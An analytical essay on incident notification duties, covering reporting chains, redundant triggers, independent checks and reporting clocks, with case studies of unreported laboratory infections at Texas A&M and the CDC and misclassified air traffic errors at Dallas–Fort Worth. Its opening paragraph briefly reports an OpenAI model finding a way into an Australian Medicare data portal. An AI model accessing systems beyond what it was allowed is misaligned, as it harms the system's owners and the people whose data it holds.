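# Redundant triggers and independent checks in safety incident notification

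## How a notification duty works and where it can fail

A notification duty is a rule or commitment to tell a named authority or affected party about a defined kind of event within a set time. Transport firms, hospitals and pipeline operators have worked under such duties for decades, and governments have begun to extend them to AI companies. A notification can fail for mundane reasons. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to report that an OpenAI model had found a way into one of its data portals. The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that almost 36 hours passed before the agency's staff noticed it in a daily sweep.

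### What notification is for

The most urgent purpose is emergency response. *Immediate notice of certain hazardous materials incidents*, a US rule on hazardous cargo published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires whoever physically holds the material to telephone the National Response Center, a government call centre. The caller has to give the time and place, the extent of any injuries, the substance and its quantity if known, and whether a danger to life continues. A fire crew would want to know most of that before setting out. The rule also requires a written report after the call.

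Faster notification costs money, and regulators have mostly argued for it on general grounds. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) tightened the deadline for notification of pipeline accidents in a package of rules, *Pipeline safety operator qualification cost recovery accident and incident notification and other* (2017). It expected quicker notice to benefit the public and the environment and to limit property damage. It estimated that the whole package would cost about $0.6 million a year, before some savings, and said it lacked the data to quantify the benefits as readily.

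A notice can also warn others. If a device fails in one hospital, the same model may be about to fail in another. A notice can also preserve evidence. Under British guidance on medical devices, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Detection and Notification*, staff should quarantine a suspect device and its packaging until the regulator's specialists have given their view. If quarantine is impracticable, staff should record the state of the device at the time of the incident. Even an accurate notice may be useless for preserving evidence if it arrives three months late, because by then somebody has cleaned or thrown away the device.

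Another purpose of notification is learning, which needs accuracy more than speed. Learning is also hard to combine with holding somebody responsible, another reason governments collect reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare. They attribute this to the two goals requiring opposite designs. A voluntary scheme will collect little if the regulator can fine companies for what they report.

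Many notification duties also cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, mainly so that people can learn from them. British aviation regulations of 1996, for example, require notice of a "serious incident" as well as an accident, and define a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate that an accident nearly occurred.

### The chain from event to action

Whatever its purpose, a notification has to get through the same sequence:

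1. The event occurs.
2. Somebody, or some instrument, detects it.
3. Somebody recognises that it falls under a notification duty.
4. Somebody sends the notice.
5. The notice reaches the right recipient.
6. The recipient acts on it.

A trigger is anything that starts this process, such as a person's report, an automatic alarm or an outside complaint. Triggers can't catch an event that leaves no trace. For example, a controller or nurse who makes a slip and corrects it a moment later may be the only person who ever knows about it, and the logs and charts may look normal afterwards.

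Recognising a notifiable event requires a reportability decision, a judgement about whether the event falls under a notification duty. The criteria for hazardous cargo are fairly clear: someone dies or is admitted to hospital because of the material, the public has to evacuate for an hour or more, or more than 450 litres of a liquid marine pollutant escapes. Even so, a driver at the roadside may not know how much has leaked, or whether the hospital has admitted an injured person or sent them home. The same rule also covers any situation that the person holding the material judges should be reported to the call centre, even if it meets none of the main criteria. That clause covers events the drafters did not foresee, but it leaves the decision to someone who may be frightened, busy or at fault.

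Sending a notice to the right place is easier in some regimes than in others. In the United States, required reports of hazardous cargo incidents, pipeline accidents and releases of hazardous substances from facilities all go to the National Response Center, which has one telephone number for them, so a caller who is unsure which law applies can still reach the right place. But a company that finds a problem in a foreign government's computer system has to work out for itself whom to tell.

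Delivery does not guarantee a response either. *Detection and Notification* quotes Cohen, a critic of American medical reporting, on the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which requires hospitals and manufacturers to report serious injuries linked to devices. Cohen complained that the law had failed to get user errors reported, and that little happened until a significant number of harmful errors had accumulated. The hospital that sent the first of those reports had therefore met its duty without prompting any change.

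### One officer and a series of steps

An organisation or a rule usually designates one person, the responsible officer, to decide on notifications and send them. The British device guidance calls for a "liaison officer" with the authority to take charge of reporting to the regulator. Having such an officer means that staff know whom to approach, the regulator knows whom to call back, and a worried nurse has the support of someone who understands the procedure.

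The arrangement also puts every step in series, which means that the whole works only if each part works. Here is an illustrative case; no study supplied the figures. Suppose that an organisation detects 80% of the events that it ought to report. Its responsible officer recognises 60% of those as reportable, sends a notice for 90% of the events so recognised, and sends 90% of the notices to the right recipient. The chance that a given event leads to a notice in the right hands is then

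0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.39

Out of 100 reportable events, 20 go unnoticed. Another 32 are noticed, but the officer does not recognise that they are reportable. About 5 reports stall before sending and about 4 go to the wrong place, so only 39 reach the right one. This can happen without anyone in the organisation being especially careless, and even though two of the four steps work nine times out of ten.

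Each figure is a conditional probability (0.6 is the chance of recognition given that somebody has detected the event), so multiplying them is valid even if the steps influence one another. The total can never exceed the weakest factor, so improving the other steps helps little. Perfect sending would raise the result from 0.39 to 0.43, whereas raising recognition from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.58. If the recipient acts on only some of what it receives, that adds a fifth factor and lowers the result further.

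The losses in this calculation need not be random. An officer who misreads the rule will probably misread it the same way every time, so a whole class of events goes unreported while the rest get through normally. The authority receives its 39 notices and cannot tell from them whether there were 39 events or 100. Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists had a similar problem with its incident data, according to a report quoted in the same textbook chapter. Earlier studies had shown that self-reporting picks up only about 30% of the incidents that an independent observer records, and the college did not know how many anaesthetics British doctors gave in a year. That scheme was voluntary, so the figure does not carry over to legal duties, but it suggests that 0.39 is not unreasonably pessimistic.

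### Four causes of failure

Notifications sometimes fail because somebody did not know the rule, but this is not the only cause, although people tend to assume it is. The British device guidance says employers should regularly remind all staff, including contractors, of their reporting responsibilities and cover them in induction training. Training does little about the other causes.

A notification duty can fail when the rule is unclear, because people who disagree about what counts will report different things, even in good faith. A pilot who knows the British aviation regulations can still be unsure whether an accident "nearly occurred" on a particular approach. The problem is worse in AI. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged, and they offered their own only as a working definition.

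Or the organisation may know that something happened and that somebody ought to hear of it, but want to finish investigating first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the Medicare delay this way to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and had since learned that it is better to inform them even with partial information. Waiting has some justification, because a premature notice can cause needless alarm and the sender may have to retract it, but an investigation can always go on longer and delay the notice further.

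The remaining cause is a motive not to report. The obvious one is fear of retribution, and *Detection and Notification* also lists the suspicion that nobody will act on the report. The chapter reproduces an account from a hospital in Attleboro, Massachusetts, where a urologist and a pathologist in 1999 found two misread prostate biopsies from a few years earlier. Fears of malpractice suits and damaged reputations arose immediately. The hospital's lawyers advised that it had no obligation to report this kind of error, but it told the state authorities anyway. Its review eventually found 20 errors among 279 biopsies. When the hospital then sought help rereading about 6,000 others, professional bodies routinely asked why it wanted to expose more errors. The staff knew what had happened and had asked what the rule required, so the pressure to stay silent came entirely from how disclosure might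 harm them.

The four causes should produce different reporting patterns. Ignorance should reduce reports of harmless and embarrassing events alike, while a motive not to report should reduce them most when the event reflects badly on the person deciding. An unclear rule should lead to inconsistency, with one site reporting what another ignores. Waiting for certainty should produce late notices more often than missing ones. The causes are much harder to tell apart in a single case, partly because people do not volunteer the less flattering explanations. A company that delayed out of embarrassment would say it had been establishing the facts, as would a company that had been waiting for certainty.

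### Three remedies

A redundant trigger can start the same notification when another trigger fails. For an accident on or next to an aerodrome, the British aviation regulations require both the "relevant person" and the aerodrome authority to notify the Chief Inspector of air accidents, so the inspector can still find out if one of them fails to report it. Redundant triggers can also arise without much design. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in which most reports to the US Federal Aviation Administration came through one central system. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere.

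An independent check is a review of events or reportability decisions by someone who neither made the decision nor answers to the person who did. It mainly affects the recognition step. A redundant trigger gives an event another route into the notification process, whereas an independent reviewer may notice that the responsible officer has set aside an event that the duty covers.

Auditors of a reporting system look for events that should have been reported and measure how many were missed, reported late or misclassified. They can read logs and records, use software to search them for suspicious patterns, or place observers where the work happens. Records are incomplete, and people behave differently when they know they are being watched. Broader automated searches miss fewer real events but give reviewers more false alarms. An audit mainly produces an estimate of how much of the reporting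 chain works, though it may also find an old event in time for somebody to report it.

All three are open to common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. If everyone in a laboratory learned the reporting rules from the same wrong manual, a second person with the power to notify will make the same mistake as the first, and so will an internal reviewer who trained there.

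### When the clock starts

A reporting clock sets the deadline for a notification, counted from a defined start. The start matters at least as much as the length. In an invented example, an organisation has three days to report an event that happened on 1 March, which it discovered on 10 April and confirmed on 24 April. If the clock starts when the event occurs, the deadline is 4 March, more than five weeks before the organisation discovered the event. The deadline is 13 April if the clock starts at discovery and 27 April if it starts at confirmation.

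American rules use all three starting points, sometimes for the same event. The telephone call about hazardous cargo is due within 12 hours of the occurrence. The written report that follows is due within 30 days of discovery, under eCFR's *Detailed hazardous materials incident reports*. When a deadline runs from the occurrence, the organisation bears the consequences of slow detection, which suits a truck fire better than a flaw that may stay hidden for months. A deadline that runs from discovery is fairer to those who could not have known, but it puts no pressure on anyone to look for problems.

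A deadline that runs from confirmation leaves time to rule out false alarms, but it also gives an organisation that prefers to wait an excuse to do so. The pipeline rule is meant to limit such delay. According to the text on FindLaw, it requires notice at the earliest practicable moment after discovery and no later than one hour after "confirmed discovery". The definition of that phrase, as quoted in the National Law Review, depends on what the operator can reasonably determine from the information available to it, so an operator cannot postpone the deadline simply by declining to reach a conclusion. PHMSA also requires the operator to revise or confirm its first notice within 48 hours of the confirmed discovery, so the first notice can be incomplete.

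Some notification time limits start when someone receives a message about the incident. Under an American rule on railroad accidents, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the time limit for an accident in a remote area starts when a railroad employee who was not at the site first hears of it.

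## Laboratory accidents that went unreported: Texas A&M in 2006 and the CDC in 2014

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that it considers potentially severe threats to public health or agriculture, such as Ebola virus, ricin and the anthrax bacterium. A laboratory that holds a select agent must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, or the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), and must report accidents to one of them immediately. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught a disease from a select agent, but the CDC did not hear about it until a year later. In 2014 staff at one of the CDC's own laboratories learned that they had shipped a contaminated sample, and more than a month passed before the agency's leaders heard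 about it.

### The rule and its responsible officer

eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) requires a laboratory to notify the CDC or APHIS immediately, by telephone, fax or email, when it discovers "a release of an agent or toxin causing occupational exposure" or a release outside the primary barriers of the containment area. The notice must name the agent and estimate how much escaped, when, where and for how long. It must also give the number of people who may have been exposed, the remaining hazards and what the laboratory has done about them. A written report, Form 3, is due within seven calendar days. The government has not amended this section since March 2005, so the current wording already applied to Texas A&M in 2006.

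Each registered laboratory must designate a Responsible Official. The Attorney General's staff vet the candidate, and the health secretary or the head of APHIS approves the appointment. The official must know the rule, have the authority to act for the institution, be physically present at the site and have every registered space inspected each year. The laboratory must also require staff with access to select agents to tell the official immediately about any release, loss or theft. Nearly everything the government might need to know therefore reaches the official first.

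A laboratory may also appoint alternates. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* explains that there can be only one responsible officer at a time, and that an approved alternate has to take over when the officer is away. This keeps the first trigger working during the officer's holiday. It does not add a redundant trigger, because the alternate has no separate role while the officer is at work, and so is much less help if the officer wrongly decides that an accident is not reportable.

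### The infection at Texas A&M

The fullest account of the Texas case is *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes, 2007), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. On 9 February 2006, a researcher helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* into an aerosol. This livestock bacterium gives people a flu-like illness and can, in severe cases, infect the central nervous system. The researcher had a PhD and had directed another laboratory for five years, but she normally worked on tuberculosis and nobody had trained her to handle *Brucella*. Her respirator and loose-fitting glasses were adequate protection against tuberculosis, which people usually catch by inhaling it, but *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes. Investigators concluded that it did so while she was cleaning the aerosol chamber.

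Nobody noticed the exposure at the time. CDC inspectors made a routine visit on 22 February and recorded 47 departures from the required standards, but found no sign of the accident. The researcher fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure, and her doctor first thought she had flu. Her symptoms persisted, and she remembered the experiment only after a specialist found an unknown microorganism in her blood. The state public health laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April, 66 days after the exposure, and she told the university authorities.

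By this point, if not earlier, the university had discovered an occupational exposure. It had to notify the CDC immediately and submit a Form 3 by 23 April 2006, but it did neither until April 2007. According to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007), the report followed an inquiry by the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin that had requested the university's records. Rhodes says the group found the lapse by chance while reading documents it had obtained for another purpose.

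Accounts differ on what made the university report. Rhodes told Congress that, according to the group, its demands for records about the infection forced the report. Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets* (2008), said that the university reported only after the group had exposed the incidents on its website. In both accounts, the trigger came from outside the university and depended on a small organisation requesting the right records.

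The early steps of the chain had eventually worked. The patient connected her illness to an exposure that no instrument had detected, and she told her employer. The chain failed at the next step, when the university should have told the CDC about the infection.

CDC inspectors returned on 16–18 April 2007. On 20 April the agency ordered the university to stop work on *Brucella* in the affected laboratory and all aerosol experiments on select agents. It later extended the order to all select agent work on the campus, the first such order it had issued to a whole institution. In July it sent 18 investigators. Their 21-page report, summarised in CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), listed unapproved *Brucella* experiments, three missing vials, poor access logs and at least seven instances in which unapproved people had access to select agents.

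Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million for many alleged violations, only one of which was failing to report exposures. EHS Today's *University Agrees to Pay $1 Million for Lab Safety Breaches* reported the agreement on 22 February 2008, although the government's archive dates it to 16 August. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* quotes a government spokesman who said that the regulations allowed $500,000 per violation and that there were more than a dozen, so the theoretical maximum was above $6 million. The $1 million was still the largest penalty the government had imposed under the select agent rules, and the long suspension of research may well have hurt the university more than the payment did.

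### Ignorance, or a reason to keep quiet

University officials said they had thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses among workers, not every exposure. This can't explain the delay in reporting the *Brucella* case, because the state laboratory had confirmed that illness in April 2006. Campus Safety Magazine's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* noted that officials had given no reason for the year's delay, and that their late report indicated that the CDC should have been notified immediately.

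There is still good evidence of ignorance. The university's biosafety officer told GAO that he was an industrial hygienist with no training in biosafety, who took the role when his predecessor retired. The university had also made him an alternate responsible officer, and he did not know what an alternate was supposed to do. *Select Agents and Toxins*, the settlement record from the health department's inspector general, refers only to "a Texas University". It alleges, among other violations, that the responsible officer was not familiar with the regulations. The university contested the allegations and denied liability, so this is weaker evidence than the biosafety officer's own admission.

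If the allegation was right, the deputy could not have made up for the officer's failure, because neither knew the job. This looks like a common-cause failure, in which one institution neglected to prepare either of the people on whom notification depended.

Ignorance of the rule only partly explains the failure to report. GAO's staff visited in November 2006 and met all the key officials who knew about the incidents. They asked whether any laboratory worker had been exposed to a select agent, which the officials could have answered without knowing federal regulations. Nobody mentioned the *Brucella* infection, which the state laboratory had confirmed seven months earlier. When GAO returned in August 2007, the biosafety officer said that he had investigated the infection and written a report. The document he supplied was dated 17 June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university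 did not explain the discrepancy.

The university had reasons to keep quiet. The CDC had not authorised it to aerosolise *Brucella*, and the researcher was not authorised to work with the bacterium at all, so an honest account of how she fell ill would have disclosed two other violations. Rhodes adds that laboratories in general fear bad publicity and losing research grants, and that people in the field generally assume an infected worker was at fault. None of this proves that anyone deliberately concealed the infection. Officials could have kept quiet out of embarrassment, or because each of them thought the matter belonged to somebody else. But I put more weight on the November meeting than on the later explanations, because the officials were asked a direct question and had a simple answer available.

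### When is a blood test an exposure?

The claim about confirmed illnesses fits a second group of cases much better. Texas A&M regularly tested the blood of people who worked with *Coxiella burnetii*, a select agent that causes Q fever. A raised antibody level suggests exposure to the bacterium. In April 2006 a clinic told the university that three researchers had tested positive. The university did not report these results either, and the CDC learned of them a year later, when inspectors investigating the *Brucella* infection came across the clinical records.

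Here the detection system worked well, but deciding whether to report the results was hard because antibody levels don't show when or where someone was exposed to the bacterium. One of the workers had recently arrived from a clinical laboratory in China where *C. burnetii* was known to be present, and another claimed to have been exposed many years earlier. CDC officials still believed the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. Experts told GAO that many of the tests had not been validated and that results vary with the agent, the person and the laboratory.

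The university at first reported every raised result, but then told the CDC that, in its opinion, an exposure should count only once the worker had symptoms. Only about half of the people infected with *C. burnetii* show signs of illness, so a laboratory that followed this definition perfectly would still miss around half of the infections. CDC officials objected that waiting for symptoms could endanger the worker and, with a contagious disease, other people.

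They also agreed that the rule needed clearer terms and said they were drafting guidance. The current text defines occupational exposure as reasonably anticipated contact with an agent through the skin, the eyes or other listed routes during someone's duties. This does not seem to require symptoms. The definition does not cover how much a blood test proves, which was the point the university and the CDC were disputing.

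### The CDC's contaminated influenza sample

The 2014 case began when a CDC influenza laboratory shipped a sample contaminated with H5N1, a bird flu virus that can kill both people and poultry. The USDA laboratory that received it found the problem in May, but CDC staff did not tell the agency's leaders, who learned of it only in July. The CDC was one of the two agencies that other laboratories had to notify about select agents, so the staff involved should have known better than most whom to tell.

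The USDA laboratory caught the mistake that the senders had missed. But it warned people close to that mistake, and someone inside the CDC still had to pass the warning on. The Sunshine Project did not depend on Texas A&M in this way, because it could publish what it found. A second trigger is much less useful if the same people have to act on both.

The wording of the duty may also have made the event harder to recognise. Highly pathogenic bird flu was on the USDA's list of select agents, and both agencies' notification sections are headed "theft, loss, or release". A contaminated sample that travels in an intact package from one secure laboratory to another has not been stolen or lost, and whether it has been "released" depends on whether shipping it counts as letting it past the containment barriers. The current CDC rule on transfers requires the recipient to report a damaged package or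 one more than 48 hours late, but it doesn't mention an intact package containing an unexpected virus. Someone could read these rules in good faith and conclude that no notice was due. They could also have used the ambiguity as an excuse, and the dates alone do not show which happened.

### Deputies, training and hotlines

In 2006 the rule already provided for deputies and training, which are natural recommendations after cases like these. It allowed alternates and required the responsible officer to know the regulations. It also required an annual internal inspection and the correction of any deficiencies. Texas A&M nominally had an alternate, and the settlement record alleges that its officer did not ensure that deficiencies were corrected. More deputies with the same poor preparation would have helped very little.

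The government rewrote the training section in 2012 and amended it again in 2017. According to the eCFR, everyone with access to select agents must now take a refresher course each year that covers incident response as well as safety and security. The laboratory must record how it verified that each person understood the training, and it must drill its incident response plan every year. These requirements should help staff who don't know that they have to report an incident, particularly if the drill includes deciding whether to notify the CDC. The rule does not specifically require that. The requirements would do little about officials who know of an infection and say nothing when auditors ask.

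The anonymous hotline is a more promising addition. The responsible officer must now give staff the contact details of the inspectors general at the health and agriculture departments, so that they can report safety concerns without going through the officer. This makes the hotline a redundant trigger. A technician at Texas A&M who knew about the infection could have used one in April 2006 without first persuading a superior. But using it is voluntary, and it helps only if somebody suspects that the official report was never sent. Unlike nuclear regulation, the rule does not give several people the same duty to report outside the institution.

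The amendments also removed some discretion over one type of event. Laboratories often kill a pathogen before sending it elsewhere, and the procedure sometimes fails. If the responsible officer learns of such a failure after the material has moved, for example from the receiving laboratory, the officer must now report it to the CDC or APHIS immediately. This rule would not have covered the H5N1 sample, where the problem was a second virus in the sample and not a failure to kill the first, but a similar rule could cover such cases.

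Inspections are the main independent check. At the time of the Texas case, the government aimed to inspect each laboratory once in its three-year registration period, though no rule required this. Stupak said that the CDC had found only minor problems when it inspected the Texas laboratory before the disclosure, and that its inspections might not be as thorough as one would hope. That is a little unfair about the infection, since the CDC visited 13 days after the exposure, when the researcher herself did not yet know she was infected. The bigger weakness was that the CDC did not return until it had the university's belated report, so inspections played no part in uncovering an infection that the university had known about for a year. The inspectors of April 2007 did find the Q fever results, because they read clinical records. The current rule allows unannounced inspections, and laboratories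 must produce occupational health records on request. An inspector can therefore compare blood tests with the notices that a laboratory has sent, which seems a much better way to find missing reports than looking round the building.

It is hard to say how well any of this has worked. Stupak told the 2007 hearing that the CDC had received more than 100 incident reports from select agent laboratories in four years, over a third of them in 2007. On those round figures, laboratories were reporting about twice as often per month in 2007 as before. Publicity from Texas may have frightened other institutions into reporting, but the number of laboratories was also growing, and more laboratories would have more accidents. In 2009, GAO reviewed four well-known laboratory incidents and attributed laboratory accidents mainly to human error and to failures of management and equipment, but that finding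 does not show what proportion of accidents laboratories report.

Rhodes told Congress in 2007 that no one knew whether the Texas incidents were "the tip of the iceberg or the iceberg". Only an audit of clinical and laboratory records could show how many incidents went unreported.

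## Air traffic control: from self-reporting to automatic detection

Government investigators confirmed in 2005, and again in 2008, that the Dallas–Fort Worth approach facility had kept controllers' mistakes out of the official count. The managers who misreported these events knew the air traffic rules far better than Texas A&M's biosafety officer knew the rules on select agents. By the 2008 finding, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both runs and regulates American air traffic control, had already promised to fix the problem.

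### How the FAA learned of errors

An operational error occurs when a controller lets two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Near an airport, controllers generally must keep aircraft 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. At high altitude, the horizontal minimum is 5 miles. In the 2000s, the FAA counted an operational error when aircraft had less than 90% of the required separation.

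Staff who suspected an error had to report it to a supervisor, and the facility then decided whether the event was reportable. It could blame the controller (an operational error), the pilot (a pilot deviation) or both, or it could conclude that the aircraft had stayed far enough apart (a non-event). If it blamed only the pilot, the file went to another part of the FAA and the event was not counted as a controller error.

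According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005), 20 of the FAA's 524 facilities had software that automatically flagged aircraft that came closer together than the rules allowed, giving them a second trigger besides staff reports. All 20 were en-route centres, which guide aircraft at high altitude. The other 504, airport towers and approach facilities, relied on their own staff to report errors.

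The en-route centres, which had software to detect errors automatically, handled about a quarter of air traffic but reported 684 errors in fiscal year 2003, against 501 from all other facilities. That is about four times as many for the same amount of traffic. The whole gap can't be attributed to the software, because the two kinds of airspace differ. But pilots, neighbouring facilities and other outsiders were the first to identify 22% of the errors at towers and approach facilities, compared with only 4% at en-route centres. Facilities without the software seem to have missed many errors that left a clear trace on radar.

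### An honour system at Dallas–Fort Worth

Anne Whiteman, a controller at Dallas–Fort Worth, complained to government hotlines in 2002 about three unreported incidents. FAA headquarters confirmed two of them as operational errors but treated them as isolated cases, so it did not discover why the facility had failed to report them. In 2004 she took her evidence to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures from federal employees. The office's *Analysis of Disclosures, Agency Investigation and Report, Whistleblower Comments* records her allegation that aircraft flew dangerously close together at least once a month on average, and that the facility neither reported nor investigated many of these incidents. The Special Counsel referred the matter to the Secretary of Transportation, who passed it to the Inspector General.

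The facility could replay recorded radar and radio traffic, but its former manager had forbidden supervisors to do so unless a controller first admitted that separation was, or might have been, lost. In October 2000 he wrote, "IN NO CASE shall [playback] data be used until an error is declared." Supervisors therefore asked the controller whether the aircraft had stayed far enough apart, and closed the inquiry if the controller said yes. The DOT Office of Inspector General replayed 15 suspected incidents from May and June 2004 that supervisors had dismissed this way, and found that five were operational errors.

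On 25 June 2004 a new manager ordered staff to replay the recordings in every suspected case. The facility had declared 2 errors that year before the order, and it declared 36 in the remaining months. The day after the order, two aircraft came within 700 feet vertically and 1.74 miles horizontally of each other and set off a conflict alarm. Staff still did not report it, even though federal investigators were there looking into unreported errors.

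The FAA's national order did not make clear whether an investigation had to include a replay, but that does not explain the written ban. One supervisor told investigators that the former manager had said his own performance ratings depended partly on the number of errors. The former manager gave contradictory accounts of the ban, but admitted that he had once destroyed a report on a confirmed error. Whiteman largely blamed a scheme that gave controllers four hours off if the facility went 90 days without an error. The investigators thought the scheme had mattered little, which seems right because it began in 2002, years after the ban.

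### The promised fix and the 62 events

The FAA promised unannounced inspections for two years, replaced the facility's quality assurance manager and put other managers on performance improvement plans. In her comments to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, Whiteman argued that retraining would not help because staff already knew the procedures and were deliberately ignoring them, and that nothing would really change under the same senior managers.

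The last unannounced inspection was in June 2005, only a few months into the two years. After that, officials in Washington and Boston sampled the facility's radar data remotely and asked its managers to fill in a self-assessment. The managers reported "100% compliance", and nobody verified their answers.

Whiteman and two other whistleblowers came forward again, and a second investigation began in July 2007. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) reports that managers misclassified 62 events between 1 November 2005 and 13 July 2007, recording 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. The events were actually 52 operational errors and 10 operational deviations, in which an aircraft enters another controller's airspace without proper coordination. Fifteen of the 52 errors fell into the FAA's two most serious categories.

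In 2004 supervisors had avoided looking at the evidence, but now they looked at it and reached the wrong answer. The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often used the sensor that showed enough separation instead of the one that fed the controller's screen. They also closed cases because, they said, controllers and pilots had coordinated before the aircraft came too close, although the recordings showed that they did so afterwards.

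The DOT Office of Inspector General called the evidence of intent compelling. The errors were obvious to experts, and FAA regional staff said the managers had ignored them when they pointed this out. Between March and July 2007, 8 of the 32 pilot deviations that Dallas–Fort Worth reported (25%) should have counted as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 (3%) at other approach facilities. Eight is a small number, but the share at Dallas–Fort Worth was slightly higher over a longer period, at 37 of 129 (29%).

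The managers' motives are less clear. Two of them told investigators that their job was to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. The investigators could not establish a more specific motive and found no evidence that pay was the reason. Pay rises depended on 30 national targets, only one of which concerned operational errors, so a single facility could hardly affect them. Reputation may have mattered more. In August 2007 the FAA gave the facility a regional award based partly on its number of errors. *Special Counsel's Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2008) states that the FAA later withdrew the award. Ignorance is a poor explanation for these decisions, because seven experienced managers agreed on them by consensus.

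Several people could have caught the misclassifications. The facility's quality assurance manager reviewed them, but worked for the managers who had made those decisions and depended on them for performance ratings. FAA inspectors who handled pilot deviations sometimes took the facility's word for what had happened. If an airline had its own confidential reporting programme, the inspectors forwarded the case to it without reviewing it. When the programme's officials concluded that the pilot was not at fault, they dropped the matter, and nobody asked the facility who was at fault. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction for controllers' errors.

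FAA evaluators audited the facility in March 2007, four months before the second investigation, but missed the problem and called its process for reviewing incidents "commendable". Investigators later found 23 of the 62 events in that process's records. The FAA admitted breaking its earlier promise, telling FlightGlobal that "our commitment was not executed upon appropriately".

### Moving the decision out of the facility

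The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended in April 2008 that quality assurance staff at every facility stop reporting to the facility's managers. Dallas–Fort Worth turned out to be unusual. The office's 2009 audit, *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors*, examined 372 events at other facilities and found only three misclassified. The auditors could check only events that a person or software had recorded, so this does not show how many errors at approach facilities went unreported. Still, managers at every facility had the same conflict of interest, and it would have been rash to rely on the others to resist it indefinitely.

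The FAA planned to transfer the investigation of lost separation from more than 300 facilities to three regional offices by summer 2009, but did not do so until 30 January 2012. The transfer made decisions about whether to report an event much more independent, because the person who classified the event no longer worked for the manager whose record it would hurt.

Before the new arrangement, at least 300 people investigated incidents, most likely part-time. The three offices had 16 staff between them. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) reports that managers at 15 of the 25 facilities auditors visited doubted whether the offices had enough staff or local knowledge. An investigator who doesn't know a facility's routes and procedures may misread an event in good faith.

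Moving the decision upwards also does not remove every reason to keep the numbers low. In August 2011 controllers at Charlotte cleared 157 take-offs and landings while a disabled airliner partly blocked the runway's protected area. FAA officials first classified these as runway incursions, but later reclassified them as non-events because senior officials judged that safety had not suffered. That judgement may have been right, but the reclassification kept the national count of operational errors almost flat that year, when it would otherwise have risen by about 9%. The regional offices also belong to the air traffic organisation whose performance the counts measure. The FAA's Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service is outside that organisation and can audit it.

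### Software as a second trigger

The FAA began developing automatic detection for towers and approach facilities in 2005. The software, called the Traffic Analysis and Review Program, compares the radar positions of aircraft and raises an alert when they seem to be too close. Dallas–Fort Worth was a test site and had the equipment in 2008, though the FAA did not plan to put it into service there until 2011.

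At first the FAA used the software only for audits. Facilities had to examine two hours of radar data a month, or about 0.3% of the total. Even this small sample revealed errors once headquarters started to check facilities' audits without warning. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that facilities had reported no operational errors from their monthly audits in the six months before the change and ten in the three months after it. The facilities had already been auditing themselves, so the most likely reason for the increase is that they now expected someone to check their work.

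In September 2012 the FAA extended the software to all terminal radar facilities, and the agency said the system was producing ten times as much data on lost separation as before. Automatic detection doesn't depend on a controller's honesty or memory. Detection alone would not have prevented the 62 misclassifications, because managers already knew about those events. A person still has to decide whether the controller or the pilot was responsible.

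Facility managers had objected early on that the software would give reviewers too many trivial alerts, since it can detect a shortfall of a hundredth of a mile. The FAA replied in 2009 that the software would fill in the form automatically for very minor cases, with no full investigation. By 2013 the FAA expected another 600 to 900 reports a day once the regional offices reviewed the data from every facility. Each of the 16 people sharing them would have roughly 40 to 55 a day on top of their existing work.

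In practice the offices investigated an alert only if the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. Under a 3-mile minimum, two aircraft at the same altitude and 2.2 miles apart would set off an alert, but nobody would investigate it. Some limit of this kind is probably unavoidable, but distance is an imperfect measure of danger. Facility officials gave the example of converging aircraft that avoid a collision only because the pilots turn or climb in response to a cockpit warning. The aircraft might still have most of the required separation, even though the controller had put them on course to collide.

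In 2013 the software also did not work with the equipment at several facilities, including Honolulu and San Juan, where the FAA might still have to rely on controllers' reports. The FAA responded that the software caught the vast majority of cases and was the best measure available. The agency agreed to write criteria by the end of 2013 for which cockpit warnings counted as high risk, and said it would hire more reviewers. It put off until October 2015 a formal study of how many reviewers it needed, because it wanted to see the new workload first.

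### Reports without punishment

In July 2008 the FAA also began the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, which lets controllers report mistakes and hazards without fear of discipline. Controllers file reports online, and analysts remove the names. A three-person committee from air traffic management, the controllers' union and the separate oversight office must agree unanimously on how to handle each report. The protection does not cover gross negligence or illegal activity.

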